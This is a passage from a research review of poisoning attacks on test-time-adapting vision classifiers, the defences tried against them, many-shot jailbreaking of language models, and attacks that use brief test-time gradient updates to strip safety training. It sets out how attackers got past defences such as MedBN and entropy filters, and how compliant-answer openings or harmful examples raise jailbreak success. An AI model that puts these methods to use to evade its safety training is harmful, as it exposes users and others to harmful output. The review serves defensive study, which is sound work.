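Ten poisoned images cut the accuracy of one DUA classifier on undamaged CIFAR-100 pictures from 76.2% to 41.8%. For a TTT classifier, 100 poisoned images brought accuracy on badly blurred CIFAR-10 pictures down to 27.0%, compared with 61.9% without adapting. TENT held up better, losing 12.5 percentage points on foggy CIFAR-10 pictures and 15.2 on low-contrast ones after 40 poisoned batches, or 8,000 images. RPL lost 7.7 and 10.1 points. Cong and colleagues think TTT is easier to attack because it updates the whole feature extractor, while the other three methods change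 only the normalisation layers.

The TTT experiment comes closest to a language model that trains on its input. The classifier takes one image at a time and uses group normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image, so poison can reach later images only through the gradient updates. The surrogate and target were trained on different images, so the attack did not depend on a copy of the target.

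But the attacker had two advantages. The changes to the pictures were up to four times as large as the ones Wu and colleagues describe as almost imperceptible, and the poisoned images came one after another. Cong and colleagues also tested a stream of 100 images that mixed poisoned and clean ones at random. On undamaged CIFAR-10 pictures, TTT's accuracy fell much less, from 93.4% with no poison to 88.5% when each image had an even chance of being poisoned.

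### Attackers with less information

DIA's attack on the whole batch uses the correct labels of other people's images. Even an insider would not have these, since this kind of adaptation is used when there are no labels. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* that the attack lost its effect on CIFAR-10-C without those labels.

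The replacement, the feature collapse attack (FCA), needs no labels, though the attacker still knows the current weights and sees the batch. In the last layer of a trained network, the features of images in the same class cluster around a common mean, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean. FCA chooses malicious images that scatter the other images' features away from these means. It also simulates the victim's update while optimizing the images, which DIA's main version does not do. FCA was nearly as effective as attacks that use labels, and in some cases produced error rates on CIFAR-10-C more than 4% higher.

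In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) took away most of the attacker's remaining advantages. Their attacker knows the weights the developer released but not the current ones, cannot see other users' images, and has to spread the poison through the stream. Every query counts towards the attacker's budget. They adapted DIA and TePA to these rules and added two new attacks. The high-entropy attack uses images that make a surrogate model spread its probability over all the wrong classes, while the low-entropy attack uses images that make it confident in one wrong class.

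The table gives error rates on other users' CIFAR-10-C images when poison arrived at regular intervals. The classifier's error without adaptation was 43.8%.

| Method | No attack | DIA | TePA | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 72.4% | 52.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
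| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work implied. This holds for the earlier attacks, which did little harm in their tests except to TENT, and for CoTTA and ROID, which blend new weights with older ones. It is wrong for TENT and RPL, which the new attacks left far worse off than if they had never adapted. EATA, which skips images with uncertain predictions, resisted the high-entropy attack better than the low-entropy one. When the poisoned images came close together, a standard attack raised even CoTTA's error on ImageNet-C from 62.5% to 72.4%.

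Su and colleagues also suspect that DIA overstates the risk from weight updates, because an attacker who optimizes against the current batch may only be exploiting that batch's statistics.

### Images that carry a trigger

Many targeted attacks on these models make them assign the target label to so many images that an operator could notice without knowing the correct labels. In *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tried to limit the target label to images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern. The attacker knows the released weights but not the adaptation method, and never sees the victims' images. A sticker on an object that a victim's camera records could put the trigger in those images.

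In the main experiment, the attacker supplied half of each batch of 200 images, the same share as in Su and colleagues' protocol. Victims' images with the trigger made up 5% of the images. With the wave pattern on CIFAR-10-C, 90% to 96% of the triggered images got the target label, depending on the adaptation method. On ImageNet-C, the range was 88% to 97% across both triggers. The lowest result was 67%, on CIFAR-100-C. Without the attack, the rate never exceeded 4%.

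The overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal. Its KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the mix without an attack was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for a version of FCA adapted to the same task. Nguyen and Nguyen also measured changes in the model's confidence and in how consistently it labelled altered copies of an image, which were harder to hide. Adding a stealth objective to the attack improved the first measure only slightly and the second not at all.

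Half the batch is a large share for an attacker to control. The success rate fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when the share was usually near 10%.

The result resembles a backdoor, but the model doesn't need to learn the trigger. According to Nguyen and Nguyen, the attacker's images shift the shared batch statistics so that triggered images in the same batch get the target label. The attack therefore requires the attacker's and victim's images to be in the same batch.

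### Whether the damage is permanent

Cong and colleagues tested whether a poisoned model recovers when it then adapts to clean images. They used a DUA classifier that scored 58.1% on blurred CIFAR-10 images without adapting. Accuracy was 66.6% after 50 poisoned images followed by 500 clean ones with the same blur, and 66.2% after 500 poisoned and 500 clean, so the model had recovered and still benefited from adapting. It recovered less fully with fewer clean images, reaching 64.5% after 20 poisoned and 100 clean. When the 500 clean images came before the 500 poisoned ones, accuracy was only 44.4%.

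DUA recovers because clean images gradually replace the poisoned statistics in its running average. With the settings in this experiment, each new image replaces at least 0.5% of the average, so at most about 61% of the poisoned statistics can remain after 100 clean images, and about 8% (0.995⁵⁰⁰) after 500.

TENT and TTT have no such built-in forgetting in the weights they train, so those weights recover only through gradient updates from clean images. Cong and colleagues report generally similar trends for all four methods and call recovery "inevitable". That is too strong, because the clean images arrived without interruption and had the same kind of damage as the images used to measure accuracy. Poison can also act much faster than clean data. In another test, 5,000 clean images raised TTT's accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points.

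Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, state that only a full reset can repair collapse, in which a model stops predicting one or more classes altogether. Their attacker sees only predicted labels and alters no pixels. The attacker keeps resubmitting images of one class that the model has got wrong, so the model trains on its own mistakes. Over 500 batches, the attack raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 28.4% to 37.2% for ROID, and from 33.9% to 47.0% for PeTTA, a method that Hoang and colleagues had proposed themselves. The effect on ImageNet-C was small, with error rates rising by a tenth at most.

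They define collapse as irreversible, but their experiments measure error only during the attack. Irreversibility is plausible for models that learn from their own predictions. If a model never predicts a class, none of its pseudo-labels will contain that class, and confident mistakes produce almost no entropy gradient. But other images also change the shared weights and could in principle undo the damage. Adapting models can collapse on long streams even without an attacker, but none of these studies shows a model staying collapsed after clean images return.

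On this evidence, poisoning lasts until the model has processed enough clean data or the operator resets it. Rifat and colleagues point out that frequent resets would remove the threat from attacks like TePA, whose effect builds up over several batches.

### What applies to language models

Language models built on transformers do not link users through batch statistics, because transformers normalise the vector at each token position separately. One user's text therefore cannot shift the statistics for another's, and the success rates above 90% for DIA and for triggered images do not show what an attacker could do to a language model.

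Gradient updates carry over when users share fast weights. A server that trains one adapter on everyone's requests is much like the online TTT classifier, and an attacker could prepare text on a surrogate model. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the released weights but not the current ones, which also fits an open model with a private adapter. Entropy updates tend to reinforce mistakes, and the same may happen in language models that train on their own majority answers.

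Language models may recover from poisoning differently. Cong and colleagues' classifier recovered because hundreds of clean images arrived after the poisoned ones. A shared adapter would similarly receive clean data from other people's requests. But in a private conversation where the attacker writes every prompt, the model might never receive clean data, and the damage could last until the session ends.

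Another difference is that most of these attackers only want the classifier to make mistakes, whereas someone attacking a language model's safety training wants a particular kind of answer. The clearest evidence on gradient updates alone comes from the TTT experiment, in which 100 images ruined a classifier's accuracy without steering it towards any chosen label. The attacks that did obtain a chosen label relied on batch statistics, which language models don't share between users.

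## Defences for adapting vision models and how they are tested

Researchers have tried to stop poisoning at each step of adaptation: when the classifier normalises a batch, when it takes a gradient step and when it keeps the new weights. They have also tried changing the images or the original model beforehand. Most of the work concerns batch statistics, because the strongest attacks exploit them.

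The value of any such test depends on what the attacker knew about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge. If an attacker instead optimizes images against an undefended model, a defence may succeed only because it disrupts that optimization, and a small change to the attack may be enough to make it work again.

### Replacing the mean with the median

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, change how a batch-normalisation layer computes its statistics. In each channel they replace the mean μ with the median η, and they measure the spread ρ around the median:

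η = median(z),  ρ² = mean of (z − η)²

The values z come from every position in every image of the batch. The change needs no retraining and works with any adaptation method that uses batch statistics.

Suppose a channel has twenty activations. Nineteen are 1, and the other, from a malicious image, is 101. The mean is 6 and the median is 1. If the attacker makes the malicious value even larger, the mean rises but the median stays at 1.

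According to the paper's theorem, an attacker who controls even one of n values can move the mean any distance, but the median stays within the range of the clean values as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of them. Malicious values can still shift the median within that range, which can be wide. If 40 of 200 values are malicious and lie above all the clean ones, the median lands at about the 62nd percentile of the clean values. With 80 malicious values, it lands at about the 83rd. MedBN also weakened gradually in tests on CIFAR-10-C, where the targeted attack succeeded against it in 7% of trials with 10 malicious images out of 200 and in 38% with 80. Against ordinary batch statistics, the attack succeeded in 22% and 99% of trials, respectively.

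The theorem does not cover the spread, ρ. MedBN still calculates ρ by averaging squared deviations, so a single extreme value can inflate it without limit. In the example, the ordinary standard deviation is 21.8, and MedBN's is slightly worse at 22.4 because it measures deviations from the median, while the average squared deviation is smallest when measured from the mean. After MedBN's normalisation, two clean activations that differed by 1 would be only 0.045 apart.

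A fully robust version would also use a median for the spread, the median absolute deviation (the median of |z − η|). Park and colleagues tried this but rejected it because it reduced accuracy too much. The table shows results for a classifier that only recomputes its statistics, with malicious images making up 20% of each CIFAR-10-C batch and 10% of each ImageNet-C batch.

| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C error, no attack | CIFAR-10-C attack success | ImageNet-C error, no attack | ImageNet-C attack success |
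|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 14.9% | 83.9% | 66.6% | 97.8% |
| MedBN | 15.2% | 19.2% | 69.6% | 0.4% |
| Median and median absolute deviation | 18.4% | 2.9% | 85.1% | 0.3% |

On ImageNet-C, the fully robust version has no added benefit because MedBN already stops the attack. The trade-off is more reasonable on CIFAR-10-C, where it lowers accuracy by about three points but greatly reduces attack success. Some of the accuracy loss may be avoidable. The network learned its weights with standard deviations, but the fully robust version uses the median absolute deviation, which is only about two-thirds as large for normally distributed values, and the paper's formula does not correct for the difference.

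MedBN gives less protection when the attacker only wants to cause as many errors as possible. On CIFAR-10-C, that attack raised the error on clean images to 31.0% with ordinary statistics and to 22.3% with MedBN.

### Statistics from outside the batch

An attacker cannot alter the statistics stored during training. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the distribution invading attack, therefore tried mixing them with the batch's own:

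μ̄ = τμ_train + (1 − τ)μ_batch

They mixed the variances in the same way. A higher τ gives the attacker less influence but also reduces adaptation. On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when τ exceeded 0.6.

In the earlier example, ten malicious images gave the batch a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.39, which brought a clean value of 2 down to 0.63. If the stored mean and standard deviation are 0 and 1, mixing with τ = 0.6 gives a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.70. The clean value then becomes 1.06, which is a smaller but still large distortion.

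Wu and colleagues also compared the statistics of all 53 normalisation layers with and without an attack, and found large differences only in the last few. Using only training-time statistics in those layers gave further protection. Together, the two changes cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 50 percentage points, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Without them, an attack using 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded every time. With 40 malicious images, even a stronger setting cut the success rate by only about 20 points.

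Another option is to use a running average of the batch statistics, starting from the training-time values. Park and colleagues tested one that gives the old average 80% of the weight at each step, so a single poisoned batch contributes only 20%. But poisoned batches also affect later averages. On CIFAR-10-C, an attack meant to cause general errors produced an error rate of 21.7% when only the current batch was poisoned and 28.8% when every batch was.

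### Filtering out suspicious images

When computing the gradient, some adaptation methods skip images that look unreliable. EATA and its simpler variant ETA leave out images for which the model's prediction has high entropy. SAR does the same and also steers the weights towards regions where small changes have little effect on the loss. SoTTA combines a confidence filter with this kind of steering and a running average of the normalisation statistics. These methods were designed more for noisy data than for deliberate attacks.

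Park and colleagues ran the same targeted attack against all of these methods. Their attacker knew the model, the adaptation method, any defence and the other images in the batch.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, no filter | 72.4% | 79.3% | 91.5% |
| ETA | 75.1% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| SAR | 77.4% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| SoTTA | 21.5% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Running average of statistics | 18.2% | 8.7% | 11.0% |
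| Mixing in training-time statistics | 33.9% | 16.6% | 32.2% |
| TENT with MedBN | 18.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Running average with MedBN | 8.7% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The filters made little difference, apart from SAR's partial success on ImageNet-C. SoTTA did well, but a running average with no filter did about as well, so SoTTA's performance is probably due mostly to its running average.

Malicious images made up 20% of the batch before entropy filtering and still at least 15% afterwards, partly because they tended to have low entropy and small gradients. This also explains why SAR's steering, which is designed to resist large noisy gradients, helped so little. Entropy filtering can protect the gradient step but not the normalisation, because the model has to process the whole batch to measure each image's entropy, and by then the malicious images have already affected the batch statistics.

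Wu and colleagues found that ETA offered some benefit over TENT against a weak attack. With five malicious images per ImageNet-C batch, the attack succeeded in 41% of trials against ETA and 76% against TENT. With 20, it succeeded in at least 99% of trials against both.

### Changing the original model or the images

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify images correctly after an attacker has altered them. Wu and colleagues replaced the standard ImageNet classifier with two publicly available models trained this way. The attack's success rate fell by about 80 percentage points with eight malicious images in a batch of 200, but it was back above 70% with 32. The test was demanding because the attacker knew the robust models' weights.

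How much accuracy robust models lose depends on the data. Without adaptation, they were about 10 points less accurate than the standard model on ImageNet-C, but adaptation closed most of the gap. On undamaged CIFAR-10 pictures, a standard network scored 94.8%, while three robust networks of the same design scored 87% to 88%. Adapting the robust networks with soft pseudo-labels, which keep the probability of every class, raised their accuracy to between 88% and 93%.

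Cong and colleagues tried adversarial training on the TTT classifier, which adapts to one image at a time. After this training, poisoned images no longer lowered its accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images. However, the classifier started from a lower accuracy, and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long. The test also favoured the defence, because the training images came from the same generator as the attack and the attacker did not adjust the attack in response.

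They also tested three ways of altering every incoming image to destroy the attacker's small changes: reducing the number of brightness levels, randomly resizing and padding the image, and JPEG compression. None prevented the decline in accuracy after 100 poisoned images, and heavier JPEG compression lowered accuracy further. The attacker had not planned for any of these transformations, which makes the negative result stronger, since an attacker who knew about them could only do better.

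### MedBN against other attacks

Park and colleagues' main attack already optimizes its images through MedBN's formulas. They designed a second attack specifically to get around the defence, with a penalty that keeps the median of the malicious values close to the median of the clean ones. Against TENT with MedBN, the second attack succeeded in 7.5% of trials and the main attack in 18.4%.

The MedBN paper takes this as further evidence that MedBN is robust, but a badly chosen attack is a better explanation. Setting the penalty to zero gives the main attack, so a well-tuned version should do at least as well. The penalty also stops the attacker from moving the median, one of the two statistics worth moving.

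The sample-wise attack that Nguyen and Nguyen published in May 2026 is a more serious challenge. They argue that MedBN resists attack mainly through gradient masking. A small change to any value other than the median leaves the median where it is, so the gradient gives an attacker little guidance for optimization. Their attacker avoids this by preparing images on the released model, which has ordinary batch normalisation, and then submitting them to the defended one. On CIFAR-10-C, between 72% and 84% of the triggered images still got the target label, depending on the adaptation method and trigger, compared with 79% to 96% without MedBN.

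This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when the attacker controls less than half of the values. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker supplied exactly half of each batch, and they report results for MedBN only at that share. The high success rate could therefore come from gradient masking, the attacker's large share, or both. Testing the same transferred images at a 20% share would help separate these explanations.

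They tested other defences too:

- **Entropy filters.** The attack images had lower entropy than clean ones, and on CIFAR-10-C the attack did at least as well against EATA and SAR as against TENT, which has no filter.
- **Trigger removal.** An older method that tries to clean triggers out of images reduced success with the patch trigger from 79–93% to 51–66%.
- **Weight averaging.** CoTTA, which averages the model's weights over time, held the attack to about 13%. A simple change to how the attacker prepared the images raised this to 41%, although the attacker still did not optimize against the averaging.

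Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that averaging cancels out brittle effects on the gradient. But by their own account, the attack works through batch statistics, which weight averaging does not protect, so it is unclear which part of CoTTA resists the attack.

### Defences that do not need batch normalisation

MedBN, mixed statistics and layer-by-layer statistics have no direct use in a transformer, which does not normalise across a batch. However, MedBN's idea of replacing a mean with a median applies more widely. Park and colleagues relate it to distributed training, where a server combines gradients from many computers, some of which may send false ones. Several methods protect the server by taking a median of the gradients. A provider that trains one adapter on many users' requests could similarly compute one gradient per user and take the median of those.

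Such a provider would face the same limit of one half, and an attacker with many accounts could exceed it. A median would also discard what only a minority of honest users need the adapter to learn. The method does not help in a private conversation, because every gradient comes from the same person. Park and colleagues extend their theorem to vectors such as gradients, either by taking the median of each coordinate separately or by finding the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. The second option requires a separate optimization, which they consider too computationally demanding for normalisation layers.

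Weight averaging can be applied directly to fast weights. The natural counterpart to mixing in training-time statistics is to pull the fast weights back towards their original values after each update. Both defences limit how far one input can move the model, but they also slow legitimate learning.

Filters can also be used with language models, but their criterion needs rethinking. Attackers got past the entropy filters with images that the model classified with high confidence. TLM, which trains an adapter on users' questions, favours text that the model predicts poorly, so an attacker would need to submit that kind of text instead. In both cases the attacker controls the quantity that the filter measures.

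The evidence for adversarial training is the most relevant, because poisoned inputs could affect Cong and colleagues' TTT classifier only through gradient steps. For a language model, developers could simulate hostile updates during safety training and teach the model to keep refusing harmful requests after them. As with the classifier, this would probably take a lot of compute and might not protect against attacks left out of training.

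## Many harmful examples in one long prompt, and what they predict about updates

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, given a few English words with their French translations, it will translate the next word. A model can also learn bad behaviour this way, and several groups have measured how the harm grows with the number of examples. Harm won't necessarily grow in the same way if a model trains on the examples.

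### The many-shot experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, were the first to measure the effect systematically. They used a model without safety training to write fictitious dialogues in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then put the real request at the end. The longest prompts had 256 question–answer pairs, or "shots", while earlier work had used only short prompts. The attack requires access through a programming interface, because ordinary chat apps don't let users insert invented replies.

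The targets were Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all leading models of 2023. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The table shows how often it gave a harmful answer to four types of request.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
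| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts had almost 70,000 tokens, and the success rate had still not levelled off. The examples didn't have to match the request. A mix of examples from every category except deception still produced deceptive answers, but examples of discrimination alone did not.

### The power law

Success rates reveal little when an attack almost always fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-probability of particular harmful answers, which is the next-token loss summed over the answer. On average, it followed a power law in the number of examples n:

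−log p(harmful answer) ≈ Cn^(−α) + K

The loss falls toward K as n grows. If K is zero, a log-log plot of the loss against n is a straight line. C sets the line's intercept, and the exponent α sets how steeply it falls.

The numbers in the next table are invented to show what each quantity does. They give the probability of a one-word harmful answer when K is zero.

| Model | 1 example | 16 examples | 64 examples | 256 examples |
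|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 8, α = 0.5 | 0.03% | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| C = 16, α = 0.5 | 0.00001% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% |
| C = 8, α = 0.25 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 14% |

Doubling C makes the model look far safer with one example, but the attacker can make up for it with only four times as many examples. Halving α squares the number of examples the attacker needs, even though it makes no difference with one example. The first model reaches 37% at 64 examples, and the third at 4,096.

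Safety training mostly changed the intercept, C. Anil and colleagues tracked C and the exponent during supervised training and reinforcement learning, and found that C rose while the exponent did not fall. They then trained models specifically to give harmless answers after attacks with up to ten examples. In tests with up to 30 examples, the exponent was again largely unchanged, so this kind of training increases the number of examples an attack needs but does not prevent it.

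The same law described in-context learning on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions. Larger models had larger exponents, so they learned faster from examples, including harmful ones.

### Replications and defences

Later work suggests that training can lower the exponent after all. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, some of them attacks that ended in a refusal and the rest harmless. On three of four test sets, further harmful examples no longer made a harmful answer more likely. On the fourth, the likelihood still rose slowly with more examples. They project that the attack would start to work there at about 256 examples, which would require four times the model's context window.

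The two results may differ because of how long the training attacks were relative to the test attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested with at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested with up to three times as many examples as they had trained on. A slope that is flat at the lengths used in training may not stay flat for longer attacks.

More examples do not always help the attacker. *PANDAS* (2025), which introduces a stronger version of the attack, found no consistent gain from longer prompts on models with about 8 billion parameters. This may be because small models retain less of a long context, or because their safety training covered attacks of certain lengths.

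Newer commercial models resist the plain attack better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that it succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a differently designed prompt in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) succeeded against GPT-5.4 28% of the time with one harmful example and 94% with five. Without harmful examples, it failed in all 50 attempts. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that in models that process images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, the success rate also rose with the number of harmful examples and fell as the share of harmless examples grew.

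Changes to the prompt can block much of the attack. Anil and colleagues put a warning before and after the attacker's text, which cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 examples of refusals before the text only cut it to 54%. Chen and colleagues added a single example of a refusal after the request, which cut the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 4.2%, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless requests. Neither group adjusted its many-shot prompts to get around these defences.

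A long-context attack may not need harmful examples. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) describes one that surrounds a harmful request with harmless passages on a related topic. A filter that looks for repeated harmful answers would miss it.

### Why updates might follow the same law

One theory of in-context learning treats it as implicit gradient descent. In this theory, as the model reads the examples, its layers compute roughly what they would after training on those examples. According to a review by Chen and colleagues, early analyses showed that linear attention can carry out updates like gradient steps, and later studies extended the idea to full language models.

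For one simple layer, the match is exact. Take a key–value layer that computes Wk, with weights that start at zero. For the loss ‖Wk − v‖², the gradient at the starting weights is −2vkᵀ. If the layer takes one step of size η per example and always uses the gradient at the starting weights, then after n examples

W = 2η Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

and the output for a query q is

Wq = 2η Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

This is linear attention, which sums the past values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Reading the examples through linear attention gives the same output as training this layer on them. Tandon and colleagues note that taking each gradient at the current weights turns the layer into DeltaNet, another known design. They add that replacing the trained network with a kernel estimator, which compares the query directly with stored examples, gives ordinary attention.

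Chen and colleagues apply the theory to many-shot attacks. They tracked how two open models internally represented a fixed harmful request as the number of harmful examples before it increased from one to 16. The representation moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests towards the one typical of harmless requests. They interpret this drift as temporary fine-tuning on harmful data.

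### Where the comparison breaks down

The match depends on computing every gradient at the starting weights, but real test-time training usually computes each one at the current weights. To illustrate the difference with an invented case, suppose every example has the same key, of length 1, a value of +1 means compliance and −1 means refusal, and 2η = 1. The table gives the output for a query equal to the key.

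| Rule | One example of compliance | Five of compliance | Five of compliance, then one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Gradient steps at the current weights | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ordinary attention | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Even in this tiny model, the effect of adding examples depends on which rule it uses. With linear attention, each new example keeps adding to the effect. Gradient steps at the current weights stop having an effect once the error is zero, and the refusal then overwrites everything before it. With smaller steps, both the levelling off and the overwriting would be gradual. Ordinary attention takes an average, so the five earlier examples still count after the refusal.

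Ordinary attention also keeps the key and value of every token, which Tandon and colleagues describe as nearly lossless recall. Fast weights compress the text and lose details, as the pass-key test showed. The lost details may include some that a many-shot prompt relies on.

A more general argument for the theory uses an exact identity. Let a be the input to a weight matrix W when the model reads a request alone, and let Δa be what the context adds to it. Then

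W(a + Δa) = (W + (WΔa)aᵀ/‖a‖²)a

The context therefore has the same effect at this point as a rank-one change to the weights. But the change depends on a, so it differs for every request, whereas a gradient update makes one change that applies to all later requests. The identity also holds for any context, so it does not show that the change points in the direction training would take.

Chen and colleagues' claimed proof that many-shot prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning assumes its conclusion, because it defines the model's activation after reading the examples as the activation after a gradient step on them. The formula also averages the gradients over the examples, so if the examples were all alike, adding more would not increase the drift unless the effective step size grew too.

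One of their results is also hard to reconcile with the first-order picture, in which the order of the examples doesn't matter. When they moved the refusal example from the end of the prompt to the start, the attack's success rate rose from 4.2% to 58%. They did not fine-tune a model on the harmful examples to see whether its representations moved in the same way.

The power law does not require gradient descent either. Anil and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which an attention head averages information from n random examples. The average becomes less noisy as n grows, so the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* instead explains the effect as Bayesian inference, in which each harmful example is further evidence that the text comes from an assistant that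 complies.

Evidence from harmless tasks suggests that the number of examples affects in-context learning and training differently. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used the same number of examples for both.

| Examples | Accuracy in context | Accuracy after Adam training | Accuracy after LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 70.4% |
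| 16 | 89.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| 32 | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.8% |

With four examples, putting them in context worked better than training on them with Adam. Going from 16 to 32 examples barely helped in context but improved Adam training by about four points. Gradient updates can therefore keep improving results after the gains from adding examples in context have levelled off. The final differences are small, and the tasks did not involve refusals.

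*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) also compares putting harmful examples in context with fine-tuning on them, but less evenly. Both methods used examples from the same dataset to bring Llama 3.3 70B closer to the ability of a stronger model. The best in-context result used 20 examples and closed 17.5% of the gap, and adding more did not consistently help. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples closed 38.8%. These results measure the model's ability more than whether it refuses, and the numbers of examples differ too much to separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data.

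### The measurement that would settle it

The direct test would give one model the same harmful examples both as context with fixed weights and as adaptation data with the examples absent from the prompt. Researchers would vary the number of examples from one to several hundred, train on each example once at a fixed learning rate, and measure the log-probability of the same harmful answers to new requests. Fitting C and α to both curves would show whether updates follow the same law as examples in context. Repeating the test with harmless examples would show how much of the effect comes from training on anything at all.

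The closest evidence comes from Antonelli and colleagues, who gave seven open models the same five harmful examples, either as earlier turns of a conversation or as training data. With the examples in context, five of the models refused every request on all ten tries. Gemma 7B complied at least once in ten tries with 42% of requests (its ASR@10), and Qwen2.5-1.5B with 34%. The average ASR@10 across all seven models was 10.9%, compared with 94.9% after five LoRA steps on the examples.

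Antonelli and colleagues conclude that the refusals disappear because the weights change, not because harmful examples are present. Their conclusion is convincing for five examples, but the plain many-shot attack needs far more than five to start working. The experiment does not show how 200 examples in context would compare with the same 200 used for training.

The amount of exposure also differed, because five gradient steps go over the examples five times, while a model with the examples in its context reads them once. After a single LoRA step, Gemma 7B's ASR@10 was 24%, lower than with the examples in context, but Qwen2.5-7B's was 100%, compared with 0% in context. The examples contained only the opening words of a compliant answer, and an attack with complete answers might give a different comparison. Feng, Qu and colleagues compare conversations with and without updates, but the earlier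 messages stay in the context in both cases.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the power law for gradient updates. Antonelli and colleagues varied the number of training examples, but only from one to five, and they measured success rates. After five LoRA steps, the share of harmful answers from Gemma 7B rose from 26% with one example to 62% with five. For Qwen3-8B, the share was already 91% with one example, which leaves little room to measure how it grows with more.

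Some models would combine both effects. A 70,000-token prompt, like the longest used on Claude 2.0, would give TTT-E2E about 70 gradient steps. Its attention window would hold only about two dozen of the prompt's 205 examples at a time, so the rest would have to affect its output mainly through the weights. The curves measured at fixed weights do not predict how many examples would make such a model stop refusing.

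## Attacks on updates that are discarded after one answer

With an episodic reset, an attacker has only the few gradient steps before a single answer. In May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues tested whether such a short update can undo a model's safety training. They assume that a provider lets customers run test-time training on one of its models, with one to ten gradient steps before each answer.

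### What the model trains on

The attacker wants an answer to a harmful request x. Antonelli and colleagues define three threat models, and in each one the update lowers the model's loss on different text.

| Training text | Loss | What the attacker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | −log p(x) | The request |
| A few examples | −Σ log p(xᵢ, yᵢ) | Five other harmful requests xᵢ, each with the opening yᵢ of a compliant answer |
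| The opening of the desired answer | −log p(y given x) | The request and the opening y of a compliant answer to it |

Each opening is about 10 to 20 tokens long and only agrees to the request and restates it. It contains no harmful instructions, so any dangerous detail in the final answer comes from what the model learned before the attack.

An attacker needs the least control when the model trains on the prompt alone, because anyone who can type into a service that trains on its prompts can carry out the attack. Supplying examples or the opening of a reply requires much more control, because the attacker writes the assistant's side of the conversation and the service trains the model to produce it. Customers of a fine-tuning service have that control. Someone who writes a web page normally doesn't, since most test-time training treats a page as text to predict, not as a reply the model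 should give.

Antonelli and colleagues match their threat models only loosely to published methods. They count training on retrieved documents as a case of training on examples, which would let a document's author put text into the training data. However, they formatted their examples as chat turns and did not test the same words inside an ordinary document. For attacks that supply the opening of the answer, they cite *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), in which a model keeps training by reinforcement learning while it works on one hard problem. That model trains on its own attempts, so no outsider supplies an opening.

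The settings in these experiments also favour the attacker. Antonelli and colleagues tuned the smaller models' learning rate and adapter settings separately for each step count, using the attack that trains on the answer's opening. They then used the same settings for all three attacks. A real provider would choose settings that make answers more useful.

### Results for supplied examples and openings

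The main tests used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Seven open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, answered each request ten times. An answer counted as a success only if one automated judge rated it coherent and another rated it harmful. The table shows ASR@10 for LoRA updates, averaged over the seven models.

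| Gradient steps | Prompt alone | Five examples | Answer opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 42.9% | 54.3% |
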